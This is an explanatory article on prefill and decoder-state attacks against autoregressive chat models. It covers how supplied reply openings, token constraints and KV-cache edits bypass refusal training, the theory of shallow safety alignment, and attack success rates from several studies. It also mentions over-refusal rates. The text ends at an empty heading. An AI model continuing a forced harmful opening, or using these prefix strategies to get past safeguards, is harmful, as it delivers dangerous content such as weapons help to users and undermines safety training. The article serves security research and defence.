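# Prefill and decoder-state manipulation attacks on autoregressive language models

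## How a chat model writes a reply and who can write its beginning

A large language model is a program that estimates what comes next in a text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, nearly all of which are autoregressive, which means they produce a reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the tokens before it. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with building weapons. Prefill attacks and related attacks get around that training without changing the request. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. In related attacks, the attacker restricts which tokens may come next or alters intermediate results that the software holds in memory while it generates the reply. The reply's first words, the restrictions on tokens and the intermediate results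 are all part of the decoder state, which is everything the next token depends on at run time apart from the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model).

### From a question to a reply

LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, a documentation page for a tool that lets programmers call many companies' models in one format, uses the example question "Who won the world cup in 2022?" The model receives this question as part of a single sequence of tokens, although on screen the chat looks like an exchange between two parties. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the manual for a widely used library of open models, the critical insight for understanding chat models is that they continue a sequence, whether or not they have had chat training.

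A chat template converts a list of messages into one sequence. Each message has a role (system for the operator's standing directions, user, or assistant), and special tokens mark where each role's text begins or ends. These markers are a convention and can differ even between models built on the same base model. Mistral-7B-Instruct puts brackets around the user's message, while Zephyr-7B, which shares its base model, labels every speaker's turn. After the question about the World Cup, the template normally adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue writing the user's question instead of answering it.

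The model now assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, written $P_M(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $M$ is the model, $x$ the request, $y_t$ the token at step $t$ of the reply and $y_{<t}$ the reply so far, which is empty at the first step. The surrounding software then picks a token. It may always take the most probable one or draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after adjusting them with a setting called temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more or less likely. Suppose it picks "Argentina". The software adds this token to the sequence, the model computes new probabilities, and the loop continues through "won the FIFA World Cup in 2022" until the model produces a token that ends the turn. The standard loop never revises a token once it is in the sequence.

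Recomputing everything at each step would be wasteful, so the software keeps a key-value (KV) cache. Each attention layer of the network turns every token into three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value. To process token $t$, the layer compares that token's query with the keys of all tokens up to $t$ and uses the results to weight their values:

$$\text{Attention}(q_t) = \sum_{i \le t} \text{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right) v_i$$

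Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax turns the comparisons into positive weights that add up to one. The sum stops at $t$, so later tokens cannot affect earlier ones. A token's keys and values therefore never change once the layer has computed them, and they can be stored safely. Hugging Face's *Caching* explains that the cache grows by one set of keys and values per layer with each new token, and that the attention computation per step then grows linearly with the sequence length instead of quadratically. By the time the model reaches "2022", the cache holds entries for the template's markers, the question and "Argentina won the FIFA World Cup in". The model uses those entries instead of rereading the text, so someone who could change them would change the context the model works from without altering a visible word.

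### The client supplies the history

If the user now asks who scored in the final, the model has no memory of the earlier exchange. Somebody has to send it again. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the guide for programmers who call Claude from their own software, describes the interface as stateless by default: the client sends the full conversation with every request. "Earlier assistant messages don't have to come from Claude", the guide adds, and its own sample conversation includes a greeting that the programmer wrote on Claude's behalf. (A newer option, still in beta, keeps the conversation on the company's side, in threads that expire five minutes after the last request.)

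This is useful to programmers, who can trim a long history or show the model a few sample answers in the style they need. But *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (Brůna, Bridges and Ek, 2026) points out that an attacker can also supply, as "previous output", text that the model never generated. Because the model is autoregressive, that text shifts the probabilities of everything after it. Role markers record where a piece of text sits in the conversation but don't prove who wrote it.

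### Writing the first words

A client can use this freedom to forge a turn in the middle of a conversation. It can go further with an assistant prefix, which is an assistant message placed last for the model to continue. The template omits the token that normally closes the message, so the assistant's turn is still open when generation starts. In LiteLLM's example, the client sends a question and an assistant message containing only "Argentina", and the model returns "won the FIFA World Cup in 2022."

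Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, give the formal definition. In ordinary generation the first token of the reply comes from $P_M(\cdot \mid x)$. With a prefix of $k$ tokens, the first token that the model contributes is

$$y_{k+1} \sim P_M(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$$

The hat on $\hat{y}_{1:k}$ means that someone other than the model chose tokens 1 to $k$ of the reply. The dot stands for every token in the vocabulary, so the right-hand side is a whole probability distribution, and $\sim$ means "drawn from". In the World Cup example, $\hat{y}_{1:k}$ is "Argentina" and $y_{k+1}$ is "won". A prefill attack uses the same operation, but the attacker picks the prefix to make the model continue a reply it would not have begun.

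It helps to ask how likely the model was to begin that way by itself. The answer is a product of one term for each token in the prefix,

$$P_M(\hat{y}_{1:k} \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{k} P_M(\hat{y}_t \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})$$

and for a request that the model would normally refuse, the product can be tiny. If it were one in a million, an attacker who could only resend the request would need about a million attempts on average to see that opening once. Supplying the prefix skips the product altogether. The model's weights are unchanged and the computation is the usual one; the attacker has merely started it from a point that it would hardly ever reach.

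Prefilling a reply differs from asking the model to begin in a certain way, because the model can ignore a request. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists such requests in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems under the confusingly similar name "prefix injection". Anthropic makes the same distinction for harmless uses, warning programmers that an instruction in the system prompt, unlike a prefill, does not guarantee how a response starts.

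Reasoning models write out working before their final answer, so a prefix can go in either the answer or the reasoning channel, the part of the output that holds the working. A prefix in the answer can remove the reasoning step, in which the model might have reconsidered. In Hugging Face's library, a prefix in the answer field closes the reasoning block before generation starts, so the model cannot reason first. A prefix in the reasoning field leaves the block open, and the model continues the working. On Claude models up to version 4.5, a request that turns on extended thinking and also supplies a prefill causes no error, but the reply contains no thinking.

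The word "prefill" has a second, unrelated meaning in the engineering literature. *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) uses "prefill phase" for the stage in which the inference engine, the software that runs the model, computes keys and values for all the prompt's tokens. The engine can do this in parallel because it already has every token. In the decode phase that follows, it generates new tokens one at a time. Every request goes through a prefill phase, even if it has no assistant prefix. If there is a prefix, the engine processes it in this phase along with the question, because those tokens are also fixed in advance. Engines also often cache the keys and values for a beginning that many requests share, such as a standard system prompt, and reuse them across requests. *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) calls this prefix caching,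 which is also unrelated to writing the model's reply for it.

### What programmers use it for

Most documentation presents prefilling as a convenience. In an earlier guide, Anthropic gave the example of a program that needs a product's name, size, price and colour as JSON, a structured format that other software can read. Without a prefix, Claude put an introduction before the data and an offer of further help after it, which the program would have to strip out. With an opening brace as the prefix, Claude continued straight into the data. The same guide suggested using a character's name in square brackets to keep Claude in character as Sherlock Holmes fifty turns into a conversation. For multiple-choice questions, Anthropic's current guide uses the prefix "The answer is (" and a limit of one token, so the response is only the letter. Groq, which hosts other developers' models, recommends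 prefilling for similar purposes in *Assistant Message Prefilling*.

Anthropic no longer accepts a prefill on its newer models. For JSON, it now points programmers to structured outputs, which make the response follow a schema that the programmer supplies. The general technique behind such features is constrained decoding, in which the software at each step blocks every next token that the schema or grammar does not allow. The guide lists "fewer refusals" among the things programmers may have wanted from a prefill. This can be a legitimate goal, since models do refuse harmless requests, but using a prefill this way is very close to the attack.

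### Refusals, and what counts as breaking them

Developers teach refusal largely by example. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the developer mixes harmful requests paired with refusals into the ordinary training conversations. The developer then adjusts the weights to make each token of the refusal more likely, given the request and the refusal's earlier tokens. Making refusals about 5% of the data is often enough to get safe replies to about 95% of harmful requests. The other main method is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for replies that people or an automatic grader prefer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's more recent variant, in which the reward depends on how safe and helpful the output is rather than on a yes-or-no decision about the request.

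Training of this kind makes refusal tokens very likely immediately after a harmful request. Struppek and colleagues argue that an agreeable prefix makes refusal less likely by changing the context to one that implies compliance. Experiments can measure how far the effect of safety training is concentrated in those first few tokens, a condition called shallow alignment. Simply training for more refusals can cause over-refusal, in which a model also refuses harmless requests. When Lu and colleagues added 1,000 refusal examples to 20,000 ordinary ones, their two larger models resisted over 90% of harmful requests, but the models in the experiment also refused more than 20% of harmless requests that sounded alarming. Over-refusal can affect routine programming questions such as "How to kill a python process".

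A jailbreak is any method that gets a model to do what it has been safety-trained to refuse. Prompt injection places untrusted text in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction, as when a web page contains hidden directions for an assistant asked to summarise it. Willison (2024) complained that people keep calling jailbreaks prompt injection. The two can overlap, since an injected instruction may produce a jailbreak, but the user is the attacker in a typical jailbreak and the victim in the web page example. Brůna and colleagues call the assistant prefix a form of prompt injection. The label fits rather loosely, since a prefix such as "Argentina" contains no instruction. Most prefill attacks in the research literature are clearly jailbreaks.

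Researchers report results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which an attack yields the unwanted output, according to a specified judge, usually another language model. Struppek and colleagues used two judges and, for their main results, required both to rate a response at 0.8 or more on a scale of harmful helpfulness from 0 to 1. They tried 23 kinds of prefix in five versions each. Their more generous measure counts a request as broken if any of those 115 attempts succeeds, and their stricter one counts only the five versions of the single best kind of prefix. As a baseline, they also sent every request 115 times with no prefix, because repeating a request sometimes works by itself. Brůna and colleagues made one attempt per request under each condition, used one judge with three grades, and counted only the top grade as a success. Both teams hid the prefix from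 the judge, because otherwise the attacker's own words could count as the model's misbehaviour. The two papers' ASRs are not directly comparable, because such differences in method can change the figure considerably.

### Four levels of access

What an attacker can do to the decoder state depends on how close they can get to the model.

1. With user text only, a person types into a chat window or an app. They control the wording of their own messages, and the company's software assembles the rest of the sequence. They can request a particular opening but cannot put it there.
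2. Some application programming interfaces (APIs), the interfaces through which other software calls a model, accept more than user text: an assistant message, a grammar, or settings such as a bias for or against particular tokens. The attacker in Brůna and colleagues' study needs only such an interface and knowledge of its message format. The provider still runs the model, so it can filter what goes in and out, or withdraw the feature.
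3. Someone with control of the inference software can fix any token at any point in the reply, replace the rule that picks tokens, write to the KV cache, and switch off filters. A company that hosts models has this control, and so would an intruder on its servers.
4. Possession of the weights brings all of that, plus the power to change the model itself. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model is in this position, and NIST notes that further training can remove a model's refusals.

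Prefill attacks matter for different reasons at different levels. A person who has the weights does not strictly need a prefix, because models already altered to stop refusing are publicly available. Struppek and colleagues used one, a version of Google's Gemma 3, to generate most of their prefixes. A prefix is still easier for that person because it needs no training run or search for a clever prompt, and it works on whichever model they have already downloaded. For a commercial service, the attack matters at the second level, where one field in a request can decide whether an outsider can write the model's opening words.

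Closing the API's assistant field may not be enough, because a model that readily continues a harmful opening will still do so if the opening arrives by a different route. Brůna and colleagues borrow a distinction from conventional computer security between a payload and its delivery. The prefix is the payload, and it can be delivered through the assistant field, a system prompt that forces the form of the output, or a setting that biases the choice of tokens.

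## Why the first tokens of a reply have so much influence

A harmful prefix is useful to an attacker only if the model tends to continue from it. Developers train chat models not to give harmful replies, but a simple probability argument shows that this training need not act on the whole reply.

### How a model can pass safety tests and still continue a harmful opening

Let $o$ stand for the opening of a reply, meaning its first few tokens. Every reply has exactly one opening, so the chain rule of probability gives

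$$P_M(\text{harm} \mid x) = \sum_{o} P_M(o \mid x)\, P_M(\text{harm} \mid x, o)$$

The chance of a harmful reply is a sum over possible openings. Each term multiplies the chance that the model starts with a given opening by the chance that a reply with that opening turns out harmful. A developer could make the sum small by lowering the second factor for every opening, but it is enough to make refusal openings so likely that the others hardly ever occur.

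Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose a model meets a harmful request with a refusal opening 99% of the time. After a refusal opening, the reply turns harmful with probability 0.001, and after any other opening with probability 0.5. The total is

$$0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.00599$$

or about 0.6%. A tester who sent 330 such requests would expect about two harmful replies and might call the model safe. Someone who forces a non-refusing opening gets a harmful reply half the time, roughly 80 times as often.

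The 0.5 has little effect on the results of ordinary testing. If further training cut it to 0.05, the success rate of a prefill attack would fall tenfold, but the tester's total would fall only from about 0.6% to 0.15%, or one or two fewer replies in 330. The 0.5 is also an average over the non-refusing openings the model would write by itself, some of which may be harmless, such as a question to the user. An attacker picks the opening, so the figure for a well-chosen prefix could be higher.

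*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case. Training could push $P(h_1 \mid x)$, the probability that a harmful reply's first token $h_1$ follows prompt $x$, to 0 and leave the probability of the rest, given $h_1$, at 1. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the two, which is 0, so the model never gives this reply on its own. But if someone supplies $h_1$, the model produces the rest with certainty.

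### A supplied opening counts as the model's own

The worked example assumes that forcing an opening does not change the 0.5. This follows from what can be called the equivalence principle, that a model with fixed weights and settings continues a supplied prefix exactly as if it had written the prefix itself. Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia (2026) state the principle in *Answer Engineering* and use it for a benign purpose. Their software monitors a medical model's reasoning as it appears, replaces or adds phrases where the reasoning departs from a clinical protocol, and lets the model continue from the edited text. In cases of sudden hearing loss, this raised the share of answers that followed the protocol from 25.1% to 83.5%, although the software never inserted the treatment that the researchers were scoring.

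The principle holds because the model's input is a sequence of tokens, with no record of who chose each one. In $P_M(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$, a token that the client supplied and a token that the model sampled enter in the same place and have the same effect. (They do have to be the same tokens. Software can split one piece of text into tokens in more than one way, and a different split is a different input.)

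The key-value cache does not change this, because the tokens fix its contents. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains this using the residual stream, a running vector for each token that every layer reads and updates. Each layer computes its keys and values by applying fixed operations to that vector, so recomputing them gives the same numbers. In the paper's tests, six small models, with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, each generated the same 30 tokens with the cache as without it.

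The principle fails when the cache no longer matches the tokens. If someone edits only the text or only the cache, the next token depends on a state that the visible words would not have produced. Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia's software therefore rebuilds the cache from the first changed token onwards. In a harmless example of a mismatch, Qasim and colleagues gave one small model the question "What language is spoken in France?" and then replaced its residual vectors with those from "What is the capital of Australia?". The model answered "Canberra" regardless of the layer at which they made the swap. Discarding cache entries also changes the output. The team tried five methods that do this to save memory, and even with three quarters of a 512-token context kept, at most 28% of the output tokens matched those from the full cache.

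"Exactly" also needs a numerical caveat, because computers round and the order of the additions affects the rounding. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) ran three models with and without the cache. In 16-bit arithmetic the two outputs differed somewhere in all 31,500 pairs of runs, but no token changed in 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds much more finely. The 16-bit result is hard to reconcile with the perfect match that Qasim and colleagues found, also in a 16-bit format, though their runs were short and used other models and hardware. Rounding may not fully explain the result, since the average divergence in the main runs was above 10 on a standard measure, compared with about 0.11 in a shorter 16-bit test in the same paper. Rounding matters for prefixes because an engine processes a supplied prefix in parallel and the model's own tokens one by one, so the rounding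 can differ and change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. There is no obvious reason why these changes should favour compliance or refusal.

The equivalence principle requires only that a model react to a prefix in the same way whether someone else inserted it or the model wrote it. The model might still react to a strange prefix, such as a sentence it would have written only once in a million attempts.

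### Evidence that safety training acts mainly on the opening

Qi and colleagues were the first to make a systematic case that real models resemble the invented one, and they gave shallow alignment its name. Others had already built attacks that exploited the effect, as Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in the conference version of the paper. Qi and colleagues contributed a common explanation for those attacks and measurements to support it.

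The measurements compare two chat models, from the Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B families, with their base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no chat or safety training. The test set, HEx-PHI, contains 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 judged the replies. The chat models' refusals were highly uniform. The Llama model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and the Gemma model with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

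The next experiment ran a prefill attack in reverse, starting the base models' replies with a refusal. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies.

| Supplied opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |

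Starting the reply with a five-word refusal cut the unaligned Llama model's rate of harmful responses from 68.6% to 2.1%. Nobody had trained these models to refuse, but they had learned from ordinary writing that a sentence that starts with a refusal rarely goes on to grant the request. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe by teaching it only to start refusing, because the base model already tends to continue a refusal once it has begun.

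To see whether the chat models had in fact changed in this way, Qi and colleagues took the 330 instructions and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 write a harmful answer $h$ to each. They stepped through each answer and, at every position $k$, compared the chat model's next-token probabilities with the base model's. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_k = \sum_{v} P_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, h_{<k}) \log \frac{P_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}{P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, h_{<k})}$$

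where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. $D_k$ is zero when the two models agree completely and grows as they differ. In both families it was far higher at the first few tokens than later on. Given the request and a stretch of harmful answer, the chat model predicted the next token much as its untrained counterpart did.

A final test measured the second factor in the chain-rule sum directly. The researchers supplied the first $k$ tokens of each harmful answer and let the chat models continue. As $k$ grew, the share of harmful outputs rose from near zero to over 50%. For the Llama chat model, the 2024 version of the paper gives 42.1% at 5 tokens, 51.5% at 10, 56.1% at 20 and 57.0% at 40. Most of the rise comes within the first five tokens, which fits the shallow-alignment account well. The plateau fits less well, because even after 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the model failed to produce a harmful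 continuation for 43% of the requests. Either some of the training affects tokens beyond the opening, or some of the continuations did not refuse but added nothing harmful.

Fine-tuning provides similar evidence. Qi and colleagues trained the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples. After six weight updates, its rate of harmful replies had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the probabilities of the first few tokens had changed most.

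### Why training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues attribute the influence of the first tokens to how models are trained. People who write example refusals don't start with part of a harmful answer and then switch to refusing, so the researchers tried adding examples that do. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the model's own replies. Once the model nearly always opens with a refusal, it generates almost no replies with harmful openings, so training almost never penalizes how it would continue them.

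Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, turns the second half of this into a theorem. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Let $h_t$ now denote the expected harmfulness of the finished reply, given its first $t$ tokens. The part of the training signal that comes from position $t$ is

$$G_t = \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\!\left[\operatorname{Cov}_{y_t \mid y_{<t}}\!\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

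The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which to move the weights $\theta$ to make token $y_t$ more likely, and the covariance measures whether choosing that token is associated with more or less expected harm. If no possible next token changes the expected harm, the covariance is zero and there is no training signal at that position. Young defines the harm horizon as the smallest number of initial tokens that determines how harmful the reply will be. Beyond this horizon, the signal is exactly zero, regardless of how long training runs or how good the optimiser is.

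This argument depends heavily on the premise that the first few tokens settle the harm, which is true only if the model never recovers from a bad opening or the scorer ignores any recovery. The worked example above doesn't meet that condition, since half of the non-refusing replies turn out harmless. Later tokens in those replies still affect the outcome, and training could act on them. But only one in a hundred samples is a non-refusing reply, and every further round of refusal training makes such replies rarer. Young bounds the signal in intermediate cases, and the bound shrinks as a position's influence on the final harm shrinks.

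Young also warns that a large divergence deep in the reply, on curves like the ones Qi and colleagues measured, would not prove that the model is protected there. All positions share the same weights, so training aimed at the opening can shift later probabilities as a side effect, without making the later text any safer. Young recommends measuring, at several depths in the reply, how likely the model is to return to a refusal.

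Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result from a different starting point in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Once a reply has begun "I cannot", the base model already predicts most of what follows, so training on the rest of the refusal has little left to correct. Formally, they assume that after some position the base model gives the next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$. The effect of the weights on the predictions at later positions is then at most a constant times $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, which is small when $\epsilon$ is small.

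Lyu and colleagues checked the assumption on two Llama base models, using 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions for both refusals and harmful answers. But the researchers defend the levels it reached by arguing that about 0.5 is already high for open-ended text, and they claim support only for a weaker version of the assumption. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the factor $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ equals 1 and the bound guarantees no reduction. The theorem describes an idealised model, and the measurements suggest that real models behave somewhat like it.

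*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers a third explanation, that the weights handling early tokens receive a learning signal from many positions at once because those tokens are part of the context for every later prediction. A late token, on this account, contributes little beyond its own term in the loss. The published version, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), reports that aligned models keep the base model's preferences at later positions in safety-critical contexts. The experiments covered Llama and Qwen models, so the pattern is not limited to the two families that Qi and colleagues examined. The explanations are compatible, and no experiment has yet separated their contributions.

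### Influence beyond the first tokens

Harmful tokens inserted later in a reply can also divert a model, even after it has begun to refuse. Lyu and colleagues cut a refusal off at a random point, appended the first tokens of a harmful answer, and had the model continue. On Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B-it, the attack succeeded more than 75% of the time. They also compared positions on a copy of the Llama model that they had trained further on ordinary refusals. A 25-token harmful span succeeded 76.6% of the time in the middle of a refusal and 75.3% at the start of the reply. With 100 tokens, the figures were 85.8% and 84.3%.

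The span's position therefore made almost no difference. In ordinary use, the first tokens have special influence because they establish whether the model refuses or complies, and the rest of the reply tends to stay consistent with them. Someone who can write into the reply can override that initial direction later on. This requires the same access as any other prefill attack, since a partial refusal followed by a harmful span is just a longer prefix.

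The most influential tokens can also come later in the output. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to write an assessment of the request, then a decision, and only then a reply. The divergence between the trained and untrained versions spread across the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded afterwards, rather than being concentrated in the first few tokens. Shallowness in Qi and colleagues' sense therefore results from how developers usually train refusals, and a different design can avoid it. But overwriting the decision could make the reply either safer or less safe, so a few tokens still had a great deal of influence over the rest.

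### What theory cannot settle

The chain-rule argument holds for any probabilities. If a model's chance of harm after a non-refusing opening were 0.02 instead of 0.5, the equation would still hold, but a prefill attack would usually fail. The theorems don't give this probability either. Young notes that a zero signal shows where training applies pressure, not where behaviour changes, because a base model may already be safe or harmful at later positions.

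Early measurements varied widely. In *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) supplied the first six tokens of the reply to nine open-weight models on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions. They first counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. By that measure, the attack succeeded 20.0% of the time on Llama-2-13B, 29.8% on Llama-2-7B, 66.0% on Llama-3.2-3B and over 92% on Mistral-7B and Falcon-7B. On Llama-3.1-8B it succeeded 73.1% of the time, but only 22.9% when a language model judged the same attack. The chance that a prefill succeeds has to be measured on each model.

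## Experiments on open-weight models

In *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*, Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023) ran one of the earliest tests of prefilling, which they called a priming attack. Other attacks on open-weight models searched for a string to add to the user's request, which could take an hour or two per request. Prefilling needs no search. Vega and colleagues tried two kinds of prefix on 485 requests from AdvBench. One was a sentence of agreement that restated the request. The other also began the answer and stopped mid-sentence, because they expected a model to be less likely to switch to refusing at that point. A second language model, given 15 examples to imitate, wrote each longer prefix in about a second.

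One of the researchers read the replies from the chat version of Llama-2-7B and judged 0.4% harmful without a prefix, 35.3% with the sentence of agreement, and 90.9% with the unfinished answer. The classifier Llama Guard classified only 66.2% of the replies as harmful with the unfinished answer, because it missed about a third of those the researcher had marked as harmful. For two Vicuna models, it classified about 85% as harmful with either kind of prefix. Some of the harmful replies were vague or possibly wrong, but the researchers measured only whether the model complied.

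### A test of 50 models

In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues published what was then the largest study of prefill attacks. They tested 50 models from six developers: Meta's Llama 3 and 4, Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.7. Thirteen are base models without safety training, so the attack had to overcome trained refusals in at most 37 models.

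The main test set, ClearHarm, has 179 requests and focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) say that they chose only unambiguously harmful questions and that attacks succeed on these less often than on older sets such as StrongREJECT.

Some of the 23 prefix strategies opened the reply with agreement, either generic or naming what the user had asked for. Others imitated an authority or a system message, cited invented literature, or began a set of instructions or a piece of code. A few disrupted the text, for example by reversing words or inserting stray characters. Each strategy had five variants, giving 115 attempts per request and 20,585 prefilled replies from each model on ClearHarm alone.

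### Why the number of attempts matters

Two automatic judges, GPT-OSS-Safeguard and Qwen3Guard, scored every reply. Let $S(r,a,v)$ be 1 if both judges rated the reply to request $r$ as harmful when the prefix was variant $v$ of strategy $a$, and 0 otherwise. With $R$ as the set of requests, the two success rates are

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{best}} = \max_{a}\ \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\ \max_{v}\ S(r,a,v)$$

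$$\text{ASR}_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\ \max_{a,v}\ S(r,a,v)$$

The best-strategy ASR allows five attempts per request, all with the same strategy, and the any-strategy ASR allows all 115.

The gap between them can be large. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of five succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^5 = 1 - 0.328 = 0.672$$

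or 67%, and with 115 attempts success is practically certain. Even a 1% chance per attempt becomes 5% in five attempts and 69% in 115.

Real attempts are not independent, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. If a fifth of the requests always succeeded and the rest never did, the average would also be 20%, but repetition would not raise it. No formula can therefore convert a five-attempt ASR into a 115-attempt one.

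In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that published comparisons of attacks often ignore the number of attempts. In one of their examples, a new attack effectively had 392 attempts per request, while the attack it was compared with had one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts give a 98% chance of at least one success. They also sent 160 requests with no attack to the chat version of Llama-2-7B, 50 times each at a high temperature. The judge counted at least one reply as a success for 83% of the requests, although some of those requests were fairly harmless.

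An attack that allows many attempts should be compared with a baseline that allows the same number. For each request, Struppek and colleagues generated 115 replies without a prefix, divided them into 23 groups of five to stand in for the strategies, and calculated both attack success rates in the same way.

### Results by family and size

The table gives ASRs (%) on ClearHarm for some of the chat and reasoning models. Each five-attempt figure comes from the best of the 23 strategies or groups.

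| Model | No prefix, 5 attempts | No prefix, 115 attempts | Best strategy, 5 attempts | Any strategy, 115 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.0 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 98.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 23.5 | 67.0 | 91.1 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1 | 81.0 | 88.3 | 96.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 53.6 | 83.2 | 96.1 | 99.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6 | 16.2 | 73.7 | 96.1 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8 | 8.9 | 91.6 | 100 |
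| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6 | 7.3 | 87.2 | 97.2 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6 | 0.6 | 32.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prefix in reasoning | 0.6 | 0.6 | 17.3 | 25.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning skipped | 14.5 | 29.6 | 90.5 | 100 |

Prefixes made the most difference on models that otherwise refuse well. On Llama-3.1-8B, asking 115 times without a prefix worked for 93.3% of requests, so prefixes could add only five points to the any-strategy figure. On Kimi-K2-Thinking, 115 plain attempts worked for 8.9% of requests, and five prefixes of the best kind worked for 91.6%. Variety might explain some of this gap, since the prefixes differ from one another and the plain attempts repeat the same words, but it is unlikely to make five attempts work for ten times as many requests as 115.

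Larger models were not safer against prefixes. In the Llama 3 chat models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the any-strategy ASR stayed between 96.6% and 98.3%. Without a prefix, the ASR was lower for the 405B model (67.0%) than for the 1B model (88.8%).

In the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family, the larger models were more vulnerable, with attack success rates (ASRs) of 69.8%, 77.7% and 84.4% at 4, 30 and 235 billion parameters. Struppek and colleagues suggest that a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token, might explain the exception. But the Instruct versions of the two larger models share that design, and both had an ASR of 96.6%, so the difference between the Thinking and Instruct versions probably comes from training or the reasoning step.

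The judges also affect the results for these reasoning models. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, the best-strategy ASR was 87.7% with GPT-OSS-Safeguard alone and 97.2% with Qwen3Guard alone, but only 32.4% when both had to flag the same reply. Each judge flagged replies to most requests, but the two often flagged different replies, so the model's apparent robustness depends heavily on requiring both to agree.

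A judge can also make two equally safe models look different. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate of single attempts, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

$$E[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Take two models with a true rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on one model, it reports 60%. If it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% on the other, it reports 46%.

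False alarms matter even more when one flagged reply in 115 is enough to count as a success, but requiring both judges to agree gives some protection. Without prefixes, Qwen3Guard alone flagged at least one reply to 69.8% of requests on Qwen3-Next Instruct, while both judges flagged the same reply for only 7.3%. On the largest Qwen3-2507 Instruct model, they did so for one request in 179. False alarms on ordinary refusals therefore can't account for ASRs near 100%. False alarms could be more common on prefilled replies, though Struppek and colleagues checked some replies by hand and found few errors in either direction.

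### The wording of the prefix

Averaged over the latest large models, the most successful strategy was imitating a system-level message, which had an attack success rate of 73.7% in five attempts. Invented citations reached 67.5%, and openings that announced a set of instructions reached 67.3%. Affirmations that named what the user had asked for worked for 47.1% of requests, compared with only 19.6% for generic affirmations. Hard-to-read text and prefixes that claimed an innocent purpose for the request did badly.

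One likely reason generic affirmations are weak is that many different replies can follow them, including a safer alternative or a refusal. Once an opening has named the subject and begun to answer, fewer continuations read naturally. But the experiment does not isolate this effect, because the more successful prefixes also tended to be more elaborate. Struppek and colleagues leave a systematic test of prefix length and structure to later work.

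No strategy was best on every model. Switching to another language, for example, worked particularly well on GPT-OSS and Kimi-K2-Thinking. A test with a single kind of prefix can therefore greatly underestimate how vulnerable a model is.

### Prefixes in and after the reasoning

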